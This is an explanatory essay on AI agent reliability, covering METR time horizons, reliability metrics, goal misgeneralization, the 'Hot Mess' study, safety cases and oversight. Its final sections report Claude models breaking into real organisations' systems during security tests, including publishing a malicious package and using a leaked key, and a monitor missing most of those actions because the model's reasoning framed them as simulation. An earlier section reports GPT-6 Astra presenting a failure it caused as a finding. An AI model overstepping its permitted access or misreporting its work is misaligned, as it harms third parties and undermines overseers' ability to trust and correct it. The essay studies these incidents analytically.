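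Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. In one experiment Bainbridge cites, a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Telling staff that some errors are tests, and reporting the real failure rate separately, might reduce this distrust. The tests would still resemble only the faults someone had thought of. Dell'Acqua suggests that companies may sometimes get better results from a less accurate AI. However, a less accurate AI makes more real errors, whereas a company can remove planted errors before they do harm.

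Another approach is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Suppose recruiters who are right 72% of the time did this with an AI that is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes were independent of its mistakes. They would disagree on about 35 of every 100 applications. The recruiter would be wrong in 24 of these cases and the AI in 11, which is most of the AI's 15 errors. But recruiters who then insisted on their own answers would do worse than the AI alone. The company would need someone more accurate to settle the disagreements, and it would lose much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

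Independent work at least gives people practice. For the same reason, Bainbridge suggested that operators run a process by hand for a short period in each shift or train on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody knows about, so operators also need to practise general ways of solving problems.

Collins would remove people from simple prediction tasks such as the one the recruiters did. The case for this is strong when the AI is more accurate alone than with a person. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, experienced recruiters gained more than inexperienced ones from the AI that was 75% accurate but less from the perfect one, apparently because they were more willing to overrule the AI.

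Removing the person is riskier when a few failures could be disastrous. In the invented example, staff supervising the most reliable system catch only five failures per 100,000 tasks. Catching those five may not justify their wages if each failure is a badly worded email, but it could if one would have deleted a hospital's records. A company that keeps a supervisor also shouldn't rely on that person as a full backup, which is how Uber treated the safety driver in Tempe.

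Some failures happen too fast for any supervisor to respond to. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight can't stop. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge thought engineers had to provide a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If they couldn't, and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the system.

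## Do systems become reliable as they become more capable?

AI agents can do much harder tasks than they could in early 2024, but their reliability has improved far less. Rabanser and colleagues found this by testing 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Other measurements are more encouraging, and suggest that the tasks agents complete 80% of the time are getting longer about as fast as those they complete half the time.

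### Four parts of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues took their definition from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which don't judge a machine by its average performance alone. They divided reliability into four dimensions:

| Dimension | What it asks | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | They compared results, actions and costs across repeated runs |
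| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | They divided its success rate under changed conditions by its normal rate |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | They compared its stated confidence with its results |
| Safety | How often does it break a rule, and how badly? | A language model checked records of its work |

Their main measure of consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is an agent's success rate on a task. For predictability, the agent rates its confidence, c, from 0 to 1 after each task. Let y be 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. Its score is

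1 − average of (c − y)²

A measure based on the Brier score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. The measure rewards both calibration and discrimination. Discrimination means being more confident on the tasks that succeed than on those that fail. An agent that succeeds at 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check.

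The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. An agent that wiped a database in one task out of 100 would still score 0.99 on safety.

### What the 15 models did

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning through several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

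Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also rephrased each instruction five ways, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed details such as date formats and data field names.

Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. This may be because GAIA's tasks are more open-ended and so offer more ways to fail.

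All the models had low outcome consistency, often solving a task on one run and failing it on another. They chose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the amount of computation they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. Testing each task only five times makes an agent look more consistent than it is. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score about 0.2 on average, although its true consistency is 0.

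Most models coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, perhaps because those tests were mild. Rewording an instruction made many of them perform noticeably worse. A customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" could therefore disrupt a model more than a tool that stops responding.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. A model's average confidence may therefore be close to its actual success rate even if its confidence is a poor guide to which answers are wrong.

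The newest models also broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and each company's most capable models complied best. Serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but smaller ones were often just as consistent or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem, so their behaviour varies more. Part of the reason may be how consistency is calculated. A model that succeeds 10% of the time at each task has a consistency of 0.64. If its success rate rises to 60%, its consistency falls to 0.04, and it only returns to 0.64 when the success rate reaches 90%. This can't fully explain the results, because it would make consistency lowest on tasks of medium difficulty, whereas on GAIA consistency usually rose or fell steadily as tasks got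 harder.

The study has several limitations. It used 26 τ-bench tasks, so each one counts for nearly four percentage points. The researchers tested only one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step) for each benchmark, and another might have produced different results. They used a language model to judge safety, and it can make mistakes. They also turned off a major source of randomness in the models that allowed it, which may make those models look more consistent than they would be in use.

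### An earlier warning about larger models

Researchers had already found a mismatch between capability and reliability in chatbots. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues studied successive versions of three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, built by an international research project. They tested the models on tasks including sums, anagrams, and geography and science questions, and classed each response as correct, incorrect, or avoidant, meaning that the model declined or failed to give an answer.

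Larger models, and those trained more heavily to follow instructions, gave more correct answers. But they also avoided fewer questions, so a larger share of their failures were plausible wrong answers. The models did better on questions that people found easy, but users could not safely trust them at any level of difficulty. A model might add two long numbers correctly and then get a much simpler sum wrong. People asked to check the answers often accepted wrong ones.

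The title overstates the findings, since the newer models were also right more often. The newest model in the study was GPT-4, so the study's figures are out of date. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration has improved, which suggests that developers have since corrected part of the problem.

### Success at least once and success every time

Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of completing a task each time it tries, and each attempt is independent. Over five attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once is

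1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%

and the chance that it succeeds every time is

0.6⁵ ≈ 8%

Pass@k measures how often an agent solves a task at least once in k attempts, and pass^k measures how often it succeeds on all k. If an agent has a 60% chance of solving each task on any attempt, its pass@k is close to 100% and its pass^k is close to zero when k is large. If it instead always solved the same 60% of tasks and never solved the rest, both figures would be 60%. The gap between them therefore depends on how inconsistent the agent is.

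METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for GPT-5, released in August 2025, on software tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded at about a third of the tasks, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest. It could therefore do about two-thirds of the tasks, but only about one-third reliably.

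The first measure is the right one when someone can easily recognise a good result. For example, a mathematician can let a model attempt a proof a hundred times and keep one that a proof checker accepts. The second is better for an airline's refund agent, which deals with each customer once and has nobody to pick its best attempt. Much of the difference between impressive demonstrations and disappointing products may come from whether someone can select the best of many attempts.

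### How small errors add up

Reliability also matters more as tasks get longer. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

To finish 99% of such tasks, it would have to get 99.99% of steps right.

Because success rates multiply across steps, a small improvement per step can have a large effect on a long task. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% raises the success rate over 100 steps from 37% to 90%. The length of task that an agent can complete half the time grows from about 69 steps to about 693. An agent can therefore appear to have become much more capable when it has only become more reliable at ordinary steps.

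An agent can finish a task without getting every step right, because it can notice and correct its mistakes. If an agent made a mistake in 1% of steps but corrected nine out of ten of them, it would finish about 90% of 100-step tasks. But an early mistake can make later ones more likely, and *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) found that the longer models reason, the less consistent their errors become.

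### Is reliable task length growing as fast?

METR's time horizons show how the length of task that agents can handle has changed. METR first estimates how long a skilled person takes on each of its tasks, mostly by paying people to do them. It then runs an agent on the tasks and fits a curve to its results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the agent works on it. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

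In METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the 50% horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The leading public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

Agents succeed reliably only on tasks much shorter than those they complete half the time. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. If GPT-5 made mistakes at a constant rate, its 80% horizon would have been about 44 minutes, so some short tasks are hard for reasons other than length.

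METR reports that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, and it expects the same at higher success rates. The formula predicts this if b stays constant as models improve, because every horizon then grows by the same proportion. The horizons can still grow at different rates between two individual models. From OpenAI's o3 to its later GPT-5, the 50% horizon rose by about half, but the 80% horizon rose by only a quarter, from 20 minutes to 25.

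Even if the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate, a large gap between them remains. If the ratio between them were the same for current models as for GPT-5, and both kept doubling every 3.6 months, agents would need about nine more months to succeed 80% of the time at tasks they now complete half the time.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, the length of task a model completes 99% of the time. Measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Extending GPT-5's fitted curve gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute, while assuming a constant rate of mistakes gives about two minutes. Both are guesses, but even the higher one is under a fiftieth of GPT-5's 50% horizon. If the lower guess is right, going from 50% to 99% success on the same task would take nearly two and a half years at the latest rate of progress METR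 has estimated.

### How solid are the horizons?

The trend in METR's time horizons is better established than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

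Estimates are least certain for long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could already do most of METR's tasks, so few were hard enough to reveal its limits. According to METR (2026), people had been timed on only five of the 31 long tasks in the collection it used that year.

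Equal multiples of task length may not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This also complicates comparisons between time horizons at different success rates. GPT-5's 80% horizon, the task length at which it is estimated to succeed 80% of the time, fell within the 2-to-30-minute range, but its 50% horizon did not.

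### Results from real work

METR's main tasks are self-contained and have results that a program can check. Agents do worse on messier tasks. The Newsroom America article *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

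OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). A manager deciding which of these jobs to give to agents would learn little from their average success rate.

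In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) used internal figures from OpenAI and Google to challenge the idea that the length of tasks AI can complete reliably is growing as fast as benchmarks imply. Naam converted a general capability index into METR-style horizons, which gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. That was 133 times Naam's estimate for work inside OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google, which implies that the companies' own 80% horizons were only about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted.

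Part of the gap arises because the companies had not measured the models that were best in September. For the same models, Naam found that the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The conversion from the index is also uncertain, and some real assignments may be impossible. If more than a fifth were impossible, no agent could reach 80% success at any length. But impossible tasks don't readily explain the slow growth unless employees began assigning more of them. Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt that METR's trend at 80% carries over to ordinary work, though they cover only a few months.

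In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against lists of what they would expect from a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements on average.

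A result that meets 65% of the requirements is still a failure, because somebody has to find and fix what is wrong. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' responses so tightly that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models. A manager who read only the conclusion would have had no reason to suspect that the length limit was the cause.

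When Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% on average and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two are roughly tied at the top of Epoch's general capability index. These tests show that models with roughly equal benchmark scores can differ widely in how much correction they need, but they don't measure whether a model would produce work of the same quality again.

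### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

One objection to measuring reliability separately from capability is that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. A model that never fails is consistent, and 100% confidence in every answer would be accurate.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect model would be reliable, but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They expect this to continue because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Until models are perfect, two with the same accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail.

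The objection is stronger for a job that stays the same. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. In that case, greater capability did bring reliability. But organisations tend to give a better model harder work, where it again succeeds only some of the time. This explains how METR and Rabanser and colleagues can both be right. Agents become dependable on tasks they used to fail, but they remain unpredictable on tasks at the limit of what they can do.

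How much reliability an agent needs also depends on whether a person checks its output. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants spread widely despite their faults because programmers could review each suggestion. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it works alone.

### Is robustness safety work or product improvement?

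If reliability mostly comes with capability, AI companies will produce it as they improve their products, and safety researchers might do more good working on other problems. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested part of this argument in *Safetywashing*, whose title means presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. Their co-author Dan Hendrycks had led the 2021 agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which included robustness.

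Ren and colleagues combined dozens of models' scores on standard benchmarks into a single capability score, then measured its correlation with results on safety benchmarks. The correlation was high, at about 0.8, for both TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that try to get round a model's refusals, was much less closely related to capability. They argued that safety research should concentrate on properties that don't improve with general progress.

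Rabanser and colleagues found that the Brier score tracked capability closely, while a measure of calibration error alone did not, because a model can improve its Brier score just by being right more often. A perfectly calibrated agent that gives every task the same confidence scores 1 − a(1 − a), where a is its accuracy. It scores 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.91 at 90%, although its calibration hasn't changed. They use this score for predictability, so their overall reliability figure partly measures capability. Rising accuracy should have raised that figure, which makes the small gains they found more striking.

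Defenders of robustness research can reply that a correlation doesn't show what caused the improvement. Companies usually put more safety training into their newest and most capable models, so capability and safety would rise together even if neither produced the other. Rabanser and colleagues suspect something like this explains why calibration and rule-following improved much more than consistency did. They can't confirm it because the companies keep their training methods secret.

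A high correlation between capability and reliability also doesn't show that the most capable systems are reliable enough. In the ImageNet re-test, more accurate classifiers did better on the new photographs, but the best one's accuracy still fell by 11 percentage points. If a hospital can accept at most one error in 100,000 cases and general progress is on course to reach one in 1,000, someone still has to work on reducing errors further.

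Developers have a stronger commercial incentive to fix some failures than others. Customers complain when an agent misunderstands a reworded request, so its developer has good reason to fix that. Customers may never notice a rare error that looks like a correct answer, and people who aren't customers may suffer the harm. The case for treating robustness as ordinary product work is therefore stronger for frequent, visible failures than for silent failures or attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to attacks.

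Robustness research can also have a downside if companies respond to a more dependable agent by using it more and supervising it less. Ren and colleagues' test can't detect this because it compares models' scores, not what people do with the models afterwards.

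## Is random failure less dangerous than reliably pursuing the wrong goal?

The agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested often solved a task on one run and failed it on the next. Such inconsistency should make a system bad at carrying out harmful plans that take a long series of correct steps. It offers no such protection when a single mistake does the damage, or when the system can keep trying until something works.

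### The agent that ignored the coin

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for a goal nobody intended. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the trained agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

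This differs from reward hacking because the reward had no flaw. On every training level, "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same place, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Putting the coin in a random place on 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

Other games produced similar results. One agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Another agent trained in mazes where keys were scarce, and earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In mazes with plenty of keys, it routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worth nothing.

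To distinguish a wrong goal from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of what an agent did. One assumes that it was pursuing some goal, and the other that it was following a fixed pattern of behaviour with no goal. The agent's goal has misgeneralized if it earns little reward and, on average,

p(behaviour | some goal) > p(behaviour | no goal)

They argue that this kind of failure might be more dangerous than a loss of skill. An agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its skills to reach "arbitrarily bad states", whereas one that has lost its skills risks only "accidents due to incompetence". In *Concrete Problems*, Amodei and colleagues had similarly remarked that an exploring agent might do more harm by following a coherent but bad plan than by acting at random.

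The experiments show that goals can misgeneralize, but not that this is worse than random failure. In CoinRun, an agent that runs past the coin does no more harm than one that gets stuck halfway, because nothing in the game is worse than missing the coin. Incompetence can also cause extremely bad accidents, such as the false alarm that Bundy feared from automated missile defence.

### Splitting error into two parts

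Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which kind of failure to expect as models become more capable. Most of them were working in or with a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, so it captures mistakes that recur. Variance measures how much the answers differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

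error-incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

A model scores 0 if it gives the same wrong answer every time and close to 1 if its answers scatter around the right one.

The tasks included difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions that test an AI's attitudes to things like being disconnected. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 family, all from 2025.

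Errors were less consistent on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models reason longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably less consistent. But a larger reasoning budget made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4.

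The effect of model size was mixed. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, they tended to be less consistent, but that trend was noisy. Separately, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

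In a summary of the work, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They don't regard such failures as safe, and they make an exception for flawed rewards. Their tasks had clear right answers, but if developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model may pursue it more accurately and steadily, and nearly all the remaining error would then be bias.

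### What the ratio hides

Error-incoherence describes the mix of a model's errors but not how many there are. Consider two invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Total error | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Model B has less error of both kinds, but its error-incoherence is four times as high, mainly because it makes so few recurring mistakes.

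The ratio behaves oddly on tests that a model either passes or fails. Suppose a model passes a test with probability p, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Then bias² is (1 − p)², variance is p(1 − p), and the two add up to 1 − p. The error-incoherence is

p(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p) = p

which is just the pass rate. A model that improves from passing 10% of the time to passing 90% of the time goes from an error-incoherence of 0.1 to 0.9.

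Hägele and colleagues scored the software repairs in this way, but over many tests at once. The ratio is then an average of the pass rates that gives the most weight to the tests the model fails most often. It can be low for a good model that always fails the same few tests, and it can rise simply because a model starts to pass tests it used to fail every time.

### What the critics disputed

RobertM, a writer on the online forum LessWrong, made the best-known criticisms in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. The first version of the study used the unqualified term "incoherence", which ordinarily suggests a muddled agent that can't pursue anything. RobertM pointed out that a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent, although it would almost never fail. A broken model that gave the same answer to every question would count as perfectly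 coherent.

RobertM also argued that the size results were mixed at best and gave some evidence against the claim that larger models are less coherent. For Google's Gemma 3 models, which the study also covered, errors became more consistent as the models got larger in four of five groups of questions, and slightly less consistent in the hardest group. RobertM thought the study could fairly have reported that errors become less consistent as tasks get longer.

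Even that finding may have another explanation. Comparing attempts at the same question keeps the difficulty constant, but on some questions long arguments may be able to reach more of the possible answers than short ones. The spread of answers would then come from the question, and wouldn't show that models become less coherent as they reason.

The study also included a survey in which one group ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The more intelligent ones tended to rank as less coherent. RobertM objected that coherence in this sense has nothing to do with the ability to cause harm. One commenter on the post gave the example of a nematode, a simple worm, which may be more coherent than a human but would be much safer for an orca to live near.

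In a reply, the research team accepted some of the criticism, agreeing that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for alignment, especially of superintelligence. They suggested that something like "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. They also noted that the study had not measured how few errors a model makes or whether its errors within a single attempt are related. In the revised version, they use the term "error-incoherence", and the summary now describes its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

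Another commenter defended the basic idea, arguing that if a model's skills carry over to new conditions but its goals don't, its failures should be consistent, as they were in CoinRun. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence of a different problem. The commenter still called the study extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI. RobertM answered that a model hiding its real aims could look inconsistent but friendly while people were measuring it.

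This defence is reasonable for the models in the study, which had little apparent reason to hide anything on a science quiz. But it supports a claim about why models fail, and the harm also depends on what a failure can do.

### When inconsistency protects people

Inconsistency protects against harmful projects that take many steps, because success rates multiply across steps. If a project takes 50 correct steps, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time has only about a 0.5% chance of finishing it. At 99% per step, the chance is about 60%, so making the system more reliable removes much of this protection.

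The protection weakens if the system can start again after a failure, because it then has to succeed only once. What matters is whether somebody stops it first. Let q be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt leads people to shut the system down. If the attempts are independent and the system can make as many as it likes, its chance of eventually succeeding is

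q ÷ (q + (1 − q) × d)

An unreliable system is much less dangerous when its failures are obvious than when they are silent. Suppose q is 0.5%. If half of all failures lead to a shutdown, the system succeeds about 1% of the time. If one failure in ten does, it succeeds about 5% of the time, and if only one in 1,000 does, it succeeds about 83% of the time.

Some harms don't require a plan. An agent can delete the only copy of a hospital's records with one command, whether it is confused or pursuing a goal. Inconsistency can make such a fault harder to find in advance. The first test would catch an agent that deletes the records every time, but an agent that does so once in 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 test runs without doing it.

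A consistent fault is easy to find only if the tests include the conditions that trigger it. The CoinRun agent would have passed any number of tests with the coin at the right-hand end.

Consistent errors also add up over many decisions, while random ones partly cancel. If a billing agent overcharges by $1 on each of 10,000 invoices, customers lose $10,000. If each invoice is wrong by $1 in a random direction, the total is typically off by about $100. Similarly, when Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, but bias stayed the same.

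Averaging out random errors doesn't help a patient who has already received one wrong dose, and an agent usually can't undo an action and retry it several times. Random errors are therefore less worrying when people care about a total or can compare several answers before acting.

### Arguments that a model can't do harm

Developers can also treat a model's limits as a formal reason to call it safe. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four arguments that a developer could use to show that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe:

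- inability: the system couldn't cause one in any realistic setting
- control: it couldn't cause one given the restrictions around it
- trustworthiness: it could, but it robustly behaves as intended
- deference: credible AI advisers judge it to be safe

To argue from inability, testers first work out how a model, or someone using it, might cause a catastrophe. They then design simpler tasks that the model would have to manage before it could cause one. If it can't do them even after special training, the developer concludes that it can't cause the catastrophe. The developer also has to show that the testers' ideas were about as good as an attacker's would be, which is difficult because users keep finding new ways to combine models with other software.

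Unreliability only weakly supports this argument. A model that fails a task 99 times in 100 can still do it, and someone who can run it a thousand times will probably see it succeed. Testers therefore have to consider a model's best attempts as well as its average.

To argue that a model is safe because it is trustworthy, a developer has to show that it behaves well in new conditions and on rare inputs that the tests may have missed. A model that usually behaves well but occasionally does something very different can't meet that standard. Inconsistency that seems harmless in a weak model therefore makes it harder to argue that a stronger one is safe.

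Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely first on inability arguments, then on control arguments, and later on trustworthiness arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly predicted that early safety cases would probably use inability arguments but that most later ones would not. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) expected both inability and control arguments to fail eventually, because both hold only if a system's capabilities stay below some level.

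By September 2026, OpenAI could no longer argue that its best model was safe because it was incapable of serious cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level that requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes combining alignment, isolated test environments, safeguards that block dangerous actions, and monitoring. These measures support arguments that a model is safe because it is controlled or because it is trustworthy.

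A company can still use an inability argument for any danger where its model remains below the relevant threshold. The arguments meant to replace these are unfinished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the company is still working towards full safety cases, and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

### Models that entered real systems

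In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Each model had to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. They also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

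The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which planned to reach its target by publishing a malicious package in a public software library. It needed an account there, and spent most of the run, which lasted nearly 1,900 actions, failing to get one. It tried many email providers and looked for a phone number before it found an email service that worked. Fifteen outside systems then installed the package. One of them leaked a password or key, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Failing at individual steps gave little protection because the model could keep trying.

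Mythos 5 generally wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the run on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified the systems as real for only about 1% of its actions. It could recognise a real system, but its judgement went wrong during a long task.

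In another case, an internal research model's target shut down partway through the test. The model ran experiments to find out whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was reaching a sealed copy. It then broke into an unrelated organisation's system, but stopped after recognising the name of a real company.

When Anthropic replayed parts of this run, the model again wrongly concluded in 75% of replays that the internet was simulated, so this mistake was typical of it. Its decision to end the attack was mostly luck, because when Anthropic replayed the moment at which it had stopped, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

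A small chance of stopping might still add up. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 200 actions about two-thirds of the time. If the same cause kept affecting its decisions, the model might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

### Skill joined to bad judgement

These incidents don't fit neatly into either of Langosco and colleagues' categories. The models kept their skills, and Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they were doing. Anthropic attributed the incidents to biased reasoning about the evidence and a reckless willingness to do harm to finish the task. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, identified its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. It attacked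 the company in four runs.

The models' training somewhat resembles that in CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right. Many of their tasks take place in simulations, where an aggressive action harms nobody in the real world. Anthropic suggests this may lead models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, though it found no definite root cause.

Anthropic tried a similar remedy here, training a version of Mythos 5 on a wider range of tasks meant to teach appropriate limits, including impossible tasks that reward a model for accepting failure. That version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, compared with about 4.1 for the released version, which was trained from the same starting point.

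A separate incident shows why consistency between runs can be misleading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. If each run counts as a pass or a failure, the error-incoherence is 34 ÷ 43, or about 0.79, so these failures look mostly random.

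That number compares whole runs and doesn't describe what happens inside one. In the incident with the malicious package, Mythos 5 followed the same plan for more than a thousand actions. Anthropic also tested whether a reminder of the task's limits would stop the model near its harmful actions. The reminder stopped it 90% of the time if it was the latest message, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier. A model can therefore be unpredictable about whether it starts acting harmfully and still persist once it has. According to the reply to RobertM, the hot-mess study had not measured consistency within a single attempt.

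Plausible reasoning can also mislead software that monitors for dangerous behaviour. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 record, the system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning made them look like part of a simulation. The system flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

Anthropic was assessing its own models, and its view changed as it investigated. In July it described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because it accepted the models' statements that they were in a simulation. It has since given METR wide access for an independent investigation. Language models graded some of the results Anthropic used as evidence, so the exact percentages are less certain than the differences between conditions.

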